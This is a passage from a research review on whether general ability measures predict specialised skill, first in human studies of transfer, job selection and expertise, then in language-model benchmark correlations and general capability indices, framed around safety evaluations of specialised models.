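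Several experiments support this account. When Chase and Ericsson showed the first student one group of digits and asked for the group next to it, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same set and 10.1 seconds if they did not. Another student invented an elaborate code based on dates and times, in which 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. But she never developed a plan of places, and she levelled off at around 18 digits after about a hundred hours.

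Faloon failed with letters because his code depended on what he knew about running, and he could not code consonants as running times. His plan of places might have worked for letters too, but he had no coded groups of letters to put in it. He could presumably have invented a code for letters and practised it, but that would have meant learning a new skill.

Chess masters have a similar advantage within their own field. After looking at a position for five seconds, a master can rebuild almost all of it, whereas a novice remembers where three or four pieces were. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) attributes much of this skill to knowledge of tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, called chunks.

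In *Far Transfer*, a short companion paper, Sala and Gobet (2017) argue that chunking implies stricter limits on transfer than the theory of identical elements does. On their account, two fields can share abstract principles and still show no transfer, because experts recall what they know only when they see the right pattern. A chess player and a general both know the value of controlling the centre, but the arrangements of pieces that prompt a good chess move never appear on a military map.

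Faloon's case also shows how training can make a general measure misleading. Among people who have not practised, digit span correlates with intelligence test scores, which is one reason the tests include it. After 200 hours of practice, Faloon's span reflected little except that practice. A test that relied heavily on digit span would have greatly overestimated his intelligence, and one without it would not have measured the skill he had learned.

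### Chess, music and working memory

A single student's case can't settle whether training ever raises general ability. Many researchers have tried to raise it by teaching children chess or music, or by training their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). Supporters argue that these activities exercise general abilities that people then use everywhere, a view close to the old doctrine of formal discipline.

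Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments on typically developing children and young adolescents. Across a range of cognitive and academic tests, those trained in chess gained 0.34 standard deviations more than those who were not. The difference was 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Intelligence tests usually set it at 15 points, so an effect of 0.1 would be worth 1.5 IQ points.

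These averages depend heavily on what the other children were doing. Some studies used a passive control group, which carried on as usual. Others used an active control group, which took up a different engaging activity. An active group is a fairer comparison because expecting to improve, or being excited by something new, may itself raise children's scores on a later test. Music training had an effect of 0.25 against passive groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

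Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, with an effect size of about 0.45, and the type of control group made almost no difference to that result. The gains were probably real, because a placebo effect should also have raised scores in the active control groups and made the gains look smaller against them.

Two years later, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined meta-analyses in a "second-order meta-analysis". They used 1,555 effect sizes from 332 samples, with almost 22,000 participants. Besides chess, music and working memory, they covered video games and "exergames", which mix mental games with physical exercise. They also included adults, older people and children with learning disabilities.

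They calculated each average in four ways, with and without passive control groups, and with and without a correction for publication bias. Publication bias makes the published average too high because journals are more likely to print positive results.

| Studies included | Near transfer from working-memory training | Far transfer from working-memory training | Far transfer from all programmes |
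|---|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Near transfer is smaller under the stricter methods, and far transfer disappears. The correction for publication bias involved some judgement. When a statistical test found no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But this choice matters little, because the uncorrected far-transfer effect with active control groups was only 0.04, or about half an IQ point.

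Most of the underlying experiments were small, with a median of about 20 people per group. Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 175 people per group to reliably detect an effect size of 0.3, and almost none had that many. Small experiments can show large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish large effects, which may explain why the early results looked so promising.

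Working memory has a correlation of about 0.70 with intelligence, according to Sala and Gobet, which is high for psychology. Yet when people trained on working-memory tasks, they got better at memory tasks, but the gains did not transfer to reasoning. Sala and colleagues suspect that the training never increased working memory itself, and that participants only learned to do a certain type of task. If so, their scores rose without any improvement in the underlying ability, much as with Faloon's digit span.

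Spatial ability shows the same pattern. It predicts achievement in mathematics and improves with practice, but by 2017 attempts to raise mathematics scores through spatial training had failed.

### Disputes over music and schooling

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". Barnett and Ceci had warned in their taxonomy against reducing far transfer to one number, which suggests more caution. Sala and colleagues partly answer this concern. If some kinds of training produced real far transfer, or some age groups showed it, the results of the meta-analyses should vary by more than chance would explain, and they did not. But the analysis covered only tests taken immediately after training, so it could not detect a benefit that took years to appear, or one that made later learning faster without raising present scores, a possibility Thorndike and Woodworth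 had raised.

The most detailed challenge is *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021), which reanalysed the data from Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of music training. The meta-analysis had found an overall effect of 0.18, and a statistically insignificant 0.06 in the studies with active control groups.

Bigand and Tillmann object that some of those control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies, for example, the control children practised with speech sounds, and the researchers then tested both groups on that skill. These studies therefore compared far transfer from music lessons with near transfer from direct practice. An effect of zero would be impressive, because it would mean that music lessons had helped as much as direct practice.

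Removing 21 comparisons of this kind raised the overall effect to 0.21. Also removing seven outlying results and the studies that had not tested the children before training raised it to 0.23. Two other meta-analyses of music training published around the same time found effects of 0.26 and 0.28.

The objection to the control groups is sound, but the figure of 0.23 doesn't fully rule out placebo effects, because it still combines studies with active and passive control groups. Bigand and Tillmann report that the type of control group made no statistically significant difference. But the p-value was 0.16, so there may still be a real difference that the studies were too few or too small to establish. They conclude that researchers can't yet reject the idea that music lessons cause the gain, and they call for better experiments. Even if the whole effect is real, it amounts to about 3.5 IQ points.

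Schooling is a stronger exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that additional years of education raise scores on intelligence tests. Sala and colleagues accept that the effect is fairly consistent but describe education's influence on general ability as modest. They argue that if years at school have only a modest influence, a few weeks of brain training can hardly achieve more.

The result is compatible with the theory of identical elements. Pupils study many subjects over several years, and spend much of that time reading, learning vocabulary, doing arithmetic and taking written tests. Intelligence tests commonly draw on the same skills, so some of the gain may be near transfer from many kinds of practice. The result shows that long, broad training can raise general scores, but it doesn't show that training in a single field can do so.

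### How much general scores can miss

The human evidence supports the claim that a specialised skill can improve greatly while scores on general tests barely change. Faloon increased his digit span about tenfold, but his span for letters was no better than average. Music is the best case for far transfer from a single activity, but even its defenders find a gain so small that it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in one pupil's scores from test to test.

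The same studies offer some evidence on whether weak learners can gain specialised skills too. In comparisons with active control groups, corrected for publication bias, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, with an effect size of 0.49 among typically developing children, 0.26 among children with learning disabilities and 0.14 among healthy adults. The children with learning disabilities improved at the kind of task they had practised, but their scores hardly changed on reasoning and other tests unlike the training. This evidence is limited because a learning disability is not the same as low general ability, and memory exercises are far simpler than virology.

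## How well do general ability tests predict specialised performance in people?

Specialised training does little to improve general ability, but general ability could still predict who becomes good at a speciality. Employers want to know whether it does, because an hour of testing costs far less than hiring the wrong person, so most of the evidence comes from studies of job performance. Smaller bodies of research cover chess players, gamblers and street traders.

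### Job performance

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on hiring. They put the predictive validity of general mental ability, roughly what intelligence tests measure, at 0.51 for performance in jobs of medium complexity, which include skilled manual work and much office work. The estimate comes from a US Department of Labor project that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Validity rose with the complexity of the work, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs and 0.40 in semi-skilled ones to 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs. Virology and software exploitation are closer to the top of this scale, where general tests predict performance best.

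However, the correlation of 0.51 includes two corrections that Hunter made. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28. Hunter first corrected for errors in measuring job performance, which raised the figure to 0.36. Most of the studies relied on supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which weakens the correlation between the ratings and anything else. He then corrected for range restriction, which raised the figure to 0.51.

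Range restriction occurs when researchers can study only people whose scores fall within a narrow band. Suppose eight people apply for a job and take a test. The table ranks them from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), first on the test and then on how well they would do the job if the employer hired them all.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
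| Job performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation is 0.83. If the employer hires only the four with the highest test scores, a researcher can observe only E, F, G and H, and the correlation among them is exactly 0. The researcher might conclude that the test is worthless, even though the four rejected applicants would have done the job worst.

Statisticians can estimate the correlation for all applicants if they know how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among employees. Hunter assumed that the standard deviation was 1.5 times as large among applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that this is far too high. In most of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, and the employers had not used the test to hire them. The employees' scores would then vary less than applicants' scores only if the employers' actual hiring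 methods, such as interviews, happened to favour people who would do well on the test.

The size of this effect depends on how closely the two methods agree. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores is 40% lower among those hired than among all applicants. When the employer uses another method that correlates 0.50 with the test, the reduction is no more than about 10%, unless the employer is extremely selective. Hunter's figure would require a correlation of at least 0.80, but Sackett and colleagues found no common hiring method with a correlation much above 0.50. They therefore dropped the second correction. After adding newer American studies and two European meta-analyses, they estimated the test's validity at 0.31.

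More recent data show an even weaker correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. One proposed explanation is that employers now care more about teamwork and other qualities that depend less on reasoning.

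### Ratings and hands-on tests

The lower estimates are still in dispute. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the revised ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading", partly because of how it treats range restriction. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) cite an earlier analysis of clerical jobs in which the uncorrected validity was almost the same in studies that tested applicants (0.23) and those that tested existing employees (0.21). If range restriction were serious only in the applicant studies, their correlations should be noticeably lower.

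Cucina and Hayes also object to measuring performance by supervisors' ratings, because a supervisor may see little of the work and may reward likeable people. Other studies had an observer score workers as they carried out actual tasks. Using data that Hunter collected, Cucina and Hayes calculate that general ability tests have a validity of 0.49 for predicting these hands-on scores (11 studies, 3,281 people) and 0.27 for predicting supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people). Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the gap does not depend on that argument.

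Sackett and colleagues respond that a hands-on test measures maximum performance. A soldier asked to fix a radio while an examiner watches will usually try hard, whereas a rating reflects months of ordinary work, including days when the soldier did not try.

For a dangerous skill, maximum performance is the right measure, because someone who wants help with a pathogen needs the model to succeed when asked, however it behaves otherwise. The correlations near 0.5 are therefore the fairest ones to use in the case for general tests. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance, which leaves a lot of room for people to be much better at the job than their test scores suggest.

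### McClelland's case for testing the job itself

The psychologist David McClelland argued in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973) that general tests predict school grades because they resemble schoolwork, and that neither the tests nor the grades predict much else. He thought employers should stop relying on such tests. He had compared eight straight-A students from a class at Wesleyan University with eight who had barely passed. Fifteen to 18 years later, he could not tell the two groups apart by their careers, because both included lawyers, doctors and research scientists. He also cited a study of scientific researchers in which the most successful third had an average college grade of 2.73 and the least successful third had 2.69.

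Both comparisons suffer from range restriction, since every student had been good enough to get into Wesleyan and every scientist good enough to become one. McClelland knew of this defence of the tests but was not satisfied with it, because a profession may turn away people with low scores without ever finding out whether they could have done the work. He gave the example of dentistry, where one large study had found that dentists with better finger dexterity earned less, even though dexterity seems a natural requirement for the job.

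He suspected that social class explained many of the correlations that did exist. Children from richer families tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and they also acquire the accent, manners and connections that help them get ahead. In one review of 50 years of research, test scores correlated at 0.45 with proficiency at selling stocks and bonds, but at −0.08 with proficiency at door-to-door canvassing. The difference may arise because selling bonds takes more intelligence, or just because it takes the right background.

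McClelland proposed instead to test people on samples of the work itself, as a driving test does. To choose police officers, he argued, an employer should find out what good officers do and test applicants on that, rather than asking them what "lexicon" means.

Barrett and Depinet (1991), *A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence*, reviewed the literature on McClelland's main claims and found only limited support for them. Even the lowest recent estimates of how well general tests predict success at work are above zero, which counts against his claim that they do not predict it. Social class also cannot easily explain why the tests predict whether a soldier can fix a radio better than they predict a supervisor's rating of the soldier. If the tests predicted performance mainly because they reflect social class, they should predict the ratings better.

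His proposal to test the job directly has fared better. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by Sackett and colleagues, puts the old and new validity estimates side by side:

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
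| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Tests designed for a particular job now tend to predict overall job performance better than general tests do. The advantage of work samples over general tests is tiny, but overall job performance depends on much besides skill.

Schmidt and Hunter also report that general ability correlates at 0.48 with job knowledge tests and 0.38 with work sample tests. These are the closest figures in this literature to a correlation between G and D, because they compare a general score with a demonstration of the specialised skill. General ability and job knowledge scores share only about a quarter of their variation, so a general test would be a poor substitute for the knowledge test. Cucina and Hayes emphasise the overlap, and argue that an employer who replaces an ability test with a job knowledge test is testing ability without realising it.

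Employers can use work samples only with people who already know the job, so they cannot use them to choose trainees. This drawback does not apply to a safety evaluation, because its purpose is to find out whether the model already has the skill.

### Chess players

Studies of jobs mostly concern ordinary competence. To study high levels of skill, psychologists often use chess, because players' ratings are calculated from their results rather than from anyone's opinion.

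*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.22 with general knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. Each of these abilities on its own accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. The correlation with fluid reasoning was stronger in young players (0.32) than in adults (0.11), and stronger in unranked players (0.32) than in ranked ones (0.14).

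Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, gave 57 young chess players an intelligence test and recorded how much each had practised. Across the whole group, more intelligent children played better, though practice had a larger influence. Among the 23 strongest players, intelligence no longer made a significant difference, and its correlation with chess skill was, if anything, slightly negative. The more intelligent children in this stronger group had practised less, which would have offset some of their advantage.

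The weaker link among better players has at least three possible explanations. Practice may gradually replace general ability, as players come to rely on the thousands of patterns they have learned. General ability may instead matter as much as before, but the players without it have given up, and those who remain differ too little in ability for a correlation to show. The correlation may also be low in any group of strong players because their skill varies less. If the first explanation is right, a person with a low score could become a master with enough practice, but if the second is right, hardly anyone with a low score will. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

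*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviewed evidence on whether general ability predicts specialised performance in several fields. The evidence from games and music was mixed, but studies of jobs more consistently found that general ability still predicts performance among experienced workers. This counts against the idea that practice eventually makes general ability irrelevant.

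### Racetrack handicappers

The best-known evidence that expertise can exist without a high IQ is *A Day at the Races*, a 1986 study by Ceci and Liker of 30 men who went to harness races regularly. The men studied each horse's published record and predicted which horses would have the shortest odds when the race began. Fourteen of them picked the favourite correctly in at least nine races out of ten, and Ceci and Liker classed these men as experts and the other 16 as non-experts.

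Ceci and Liker then had the men compare 50 pairs of invented horses to work out how each man combined the information. The experts changed the weight they gave to one fact in light of several others, rather than just adding up a horse's good and bad points. For example, a slow finishing time might count for little if the horse had been forced wide on a bend. The average IQ was about 100 in both groups, and IQ had almost no correlation with how complex a man's reasoning was. One of the experts was a construction worker with an IQ of 85, and one of the non-experts was a lawyer with an IQ of 118.

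Detterman and Spry (1988) objected that such a small sample, with measures of uncertain reliability, could not establish that intelligence is unrelated to handicapping skill. With 30 people, an observed correlation of 0 is statistically compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.36, and within the 14 experts alone it is compatible with one above 0.5. Handicapping could therefore depend on intelligence at least as much as chess does, and the study would quite likely have missed it.

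One clear case, such as the construction worker, is enough to show that a low score does not rule out a skill, although showing that two things are uncorrelated takes a large sample. Intelligence tests have a margin of error of several points, so his true score might have been 90, which is still below average. He is a limited example of expertise, however, because his skill was in predicting the odds, not in making money from them.

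A general test would not have revealed these experts' skill at all. *A day at the stock market* (Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn), a follow-up study of the same kind of reasoning, found that people did not apply it to an unfamiliar problem until someone showed them the similarity. The training studies found the same weak far transfer, which means that a test using unfamiliar problems can miss a skill someone has.

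### Arithmetic in the street

A test can also miss a skill in the subject it covers. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold fruit, coconuts and snacks in Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers, bought unusual quantities and asked for the total or the change. The children answered 98% of the 63 questions correctly.

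Within about a week, the researchers gave the same children a formal written test using numbers that each child had already handled correctly, or closely related ones. The children correctly answered 74% of the word problems about buying and selling, but only 37% of the bare sums.

One 12-year-old was selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer asked for four, he started from the price of three, which he knew was 105, added 30 and then 5, and correctly answered 140. In the formal test, he had to work out 35 × 4. He tried the method taught in school, but added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of after, and wrote 200. At his stall, he would probably have noticed that this was too much for four coconuts.

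With only five children, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too wide to be chance. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, a much later study of other young market sellers, found that they had not simply memorised their own prices, since many could also work out hypothetical sales of goods they did not sell.

An examiner who saw only the written sums would have concluded that the Brazilian children could barely multiply. The children had the skill, but the test's format did not bring it out, which is a failure of elicitation. This is more worrying than the failure at the racetrack, because most people would trust an arithmetic test to measure arithmetic, while nobody would expect an IQ test to measure knowledge of horses.

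### Savants

Savants combine a serious disability with a striking skill, usually in music, drawing, mental arithmetic or naming the weekday of any date. *The Mind of a Savant*, a 1995 book by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, describes an unusual case, a man they call Christopher. He could not look after himself and scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests, yet he could read, write or converse in more than 15 languages. His verbal scores were much better than his non-verbal ones. Averaging the two into a single index would have placed him below average and hidden both his disability and his talent.

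Most savant skills are much narrower than Christopher's. Naming the weekday of a date, for example, takes a few regular steps and doesn't require planning a project or recovering from a failed experiment. Savants therefore show that some impressive skills don't require general ability, but they are weaker evidence about skills that depend on long sequences of varied tasks.

### Speed of learning and the minimum-ability hypothesis

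The strongest evidence for general tests concerns learning. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability at 0.56 for performance in job training, higher than their figure for performance on the job. Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy schools that found a validity of 0.55. Sackett and colleagues accept that general ability is the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, but note that nobody has yet re-examined the older training figures for the flaw they found in the other figures.

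A person with a low score will tend to learn a speciality more slowly. *Rethinking Expertise* (Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing, 2015) notes broad agreement that expertise takes a long period of practice. Slow learners will therefore often run out of time, money or patience, even if they could eventually learn the speciality. Most people could not train for three times as long as their classmates, but a company that wants a model to be good at one thing can often pay for more data and computation.

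Some fields may also require a minimum of general ability, below which no amount of practice is enough. This minimum-ability hypothesis is the version of the argument that would help a developer most, because if general ability were a prerequisite for the skill, nobody with low general ability would be highly skilled.

Researchers have sometimes inferred from experts' high average test scores that a skill requires some minimum score. *The general intelligence and spatial abilities of gifted young Belgian chess players* (1992) tested 33 tournament players aged 8 to 13, found an average IQ of 121, and took this as a sign that a high standard of chess requires high intelligence. But an average of 121 is compatible with several children scoring around 100, and one strong player with an IQ of 100 would be enough to refute a minimum of 110. Children who enter tournaments may also come from families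 and schools where scores are high anyway, which would raise the average even if chess didn't require high intelligence.

Studies of individuals have found that some skills require only a low minimum IQ, or none at all. The minimum cannot be much above 85 for predicting racetrack odds, and it is lower still for calendar calculation. It could well be higher for virology, which involves reading difficult papers and working out why an experiment failed. General ability tests predict performance better in professional jobs than in unskilled ones, which is consistent with complex work having a higher minimum. But the same pattern would occur if ability helped more in complex jobs without being strictly necessary. The question is hard to study in the professions because universities turn away most low scorers, so researchers rarely see whether they would have succeeded.

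### How often low scorers become specialists

Studies that select people for their expertise and then look at their test scores can show what share of experts have low scores. A safety decision depends on the share of low scorers who are experts, which can be very different. Even if half of all expert handicappers had below-average IQs, almost nobody with a below-average IQ would be an expert handicapper, because so few people are.

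Surveys of savants come closer to measuring how often people with low general ability have an exceptional specialised skill. In a 2009 review, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert cited a survey in which about 1 in 2,000 people with intellectual disabilities living in institutions had a savant skill. In another survey, of 5,400 autistic children, parents reported special abilities in about 1 in 10. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second relies on parents' judgement and many autistic children do not have low general scores. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the rate of exceptions depends heavily on the group studied.

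Opportunity also affects how often low scorers are exceptions. McClelland reproduces figures from a study that followed 237 American sixth-graders and recorded who went on to college. About 8% of the 129 children in the lower IQ group went, compared with almost half of those in the higher group, so a low score seems a fairly good reason to expect that a child will not go to college. Among the low scorers, the figure was 5% for children from lower-status families and 18% for those from higher-status families. At the same level of IQ, the children with more money and encouragement were more than three times as likely to be exceptions.

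Going to college is not a specialised skill, and these were small groups in one town, but the same reasoning applies to skills that people acquire only through training. In the general population, low scorers rarely become specialists, partly because they learn more slowly and partly because few of them get the training. The second reason no longer applies once someone sets out to train them. Psychologists have little data on how often low scorers succeed after years of good instruction in one field, because schools and employers seldom give them the chance. That success rate would be the most relevant figure for a specialised model.

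## How closely do different skills move together in language models?

Language models that do well in mathematics usually do well in coding, science and general knowledge too. Scores in different subjects are more strongly correlated across models than across people. Researchers can study this correlation by giving hundreds of models the same tests and by training a model in one field, which can take days rather than the years a person needs. How far a developer can rely on the correlation depends on what causes it.

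### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is an invented one:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 40 |

A researcher first subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The researcher then correlates every pair of columns. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and biology, and coding correlates at 0.7 with biology.

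The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it serves as the general factor. In this table the three weights are almost equal, so the component is close to a plain average. It captures 84% of the variation in scores. Model C ranks above model B on this component, even though B is better at biology.

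The percentage depends partly on the number of tests. If m tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is:

(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

Four completely unrelated tests would still give a share of 25%, because each accounts for a quarter of the variation, while forty would give 2.5%. A given share is therefore weaker evidence that skills move together when it comes from fewer tests, so it helps to convert each share back into an average correlation.

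### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. The accompanying notes give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, so these numbers are slightly uncertain. The gap between categories is small, so a coding test predicts how models will rank in mathematics almost as well as how they will rank on another coding test.

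By the formula above, if the average correlation is 0.73, a general factor accounts for about 75% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same share in a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call the factor general achievement, because the scores seemed to reflect what models had learned more than an ability to solve new problems.

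Greg Burnham reported a lower figure in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component captured about half the variation. Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This probably left out many of the oldest and weakest models, whose low scores on everything would have raised the correlations. The benchmarks were also more varied, and included tests of watching videos and operating a computer.

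Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the factor over time using one benchmark of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. It captured 64% among four models released after that, when developers had begun to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

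| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% | About 0.5 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | About 0.65 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | About 0.7 |
| Krakauer, 2023 to early 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Krakauer, from late 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

The correlations for Krakauer are the reported averages, and the others are approximations calculated from the formula. In people, according to Krakauer, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. All the figures for models except the lowest are above that range.

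Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish that the fall from 92% to 64% is real. A real fall would be important because it would mean that skills had started to move together less closely. The four models were also all strong, so the drop may partly reflect range restriction, the same problem that affects studies of hired employees. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones in, the share never dropped below 90%.

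Neither calculation quite suits a safety decision. A developer usually compares a new model with others of its time, so a correlation that depends on including models from 2023 is of little use. But too few recent models have scores on all the same tests to give a reliable figure.

### Hazardous-knowledge tests

None of these figures directly concerns a dangerous skill. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came closer by correlating 46 models' results on a range of safety tests with a general score calculated from 14 ordinary benchmarks. It did this separately for 24 base models, which had only been pre-trained, and 22 chat models, which had also been trained to follow instructions.

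On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the correlations with the general score were very high:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploiting vulnerabilities | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign, because they count a high score on a hazardous test as a bad result.

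The high correlations support using general scores as a proxy, but the two kinds of test are similar. The 14 ordinary benchmarks included medical exam and graduate-level science questions, many of them multiple-choice like those in WMDP. A model trained on a lot of biology text will do well on both kinds of test.

The exploitation test is closer to actual hacking, and its scores correlated much less strongly with general scores. One possible reason is that general ability contributes less to practical skill than to textbook knowledge. Another is that most of these models, from 2024 or earlier, could do so little of the task that their scores were largely noise. The correlations can't distinguish the two explanations.

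The 2026 studies of the general factor focus on ordinary benchmarks, so they don't update these numbers. Epoch AI has since built a separate cybersecurity index that uses many tests its general index leaves out. A similar index for practical laboratory skills would show whether the high WMDP correlations hold beyond written questions.

### Why the correlations may mislead

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability in children because both increase with age. Krakauer found that release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing that trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%.

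Epoch AI gives an example of how much the range of release dates matters. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any other test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that different tests can rank them differently.

The remaining 77% could reflect how much computation went into each model, because companies release large and small models in the same month. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the general score correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard of open models and also concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. If so, a general score adds little to the compute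 thresholds in the EU AI Act and shares their weakness.

Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and they work to raise scores on the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at. Two skills may therefore improve together across models because every developer works on both, even if neither skill helps the other. Human intelligence testing has no close parallel, since people don't spend their childhoods preparing for the tests.

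Tests that resemble each other produce a strong general factor, so the result depends on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models three puzzles adapted from psychology. The models' average puzzle score had a correlation of 0.86 with their average score on ordinary benchmarks. But for one version of a puzzle, in which the model had to complete a pattern of shapes in an image, the correlation was only 0.09. The two averages don't show this, and the exact figures are uncertain with so few models.

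Factor analysis is also limited to detecting skills on which models differ, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* points out. If every model of a generation lacks a skill, their scores on it don't vary, so it has no effect on the factor. The correlations would therefore not reveal a dangerous skill that no model yet has, or help predict which model might acquire it first. Different researchers have so far found one, two or three factors, and the paper attributes these conflicting results to changing models and narrow sets of tests.

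### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, so the index links models through the benchmarks they share. If one model has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has results on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale.

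The method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how quickly scores on it rise with ability. A model gets a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are partly circular because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

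Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), warns that highly specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". This case matters most for a safety decision. Some specialised models may have no ECI score at all, because Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks and few people would test a virology model on competition mathematics or software engineering.

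Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indices can reveal a speciality that is not visible in the general index, but only in the three fields they cover.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

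Burnham proposes two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

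Skills may correlate across language models because they depend on a shared underlying ability, or only because developers train them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. If the ability is shared, training that made a model dangerous at virology would also raise its mathematics score, so a low score would be reassuring even for a model that someone had specialised. If the correlation comes only from training everything at once, it could disappear when someone specialises a model, and a low mathematics score would then be much less reassuring.

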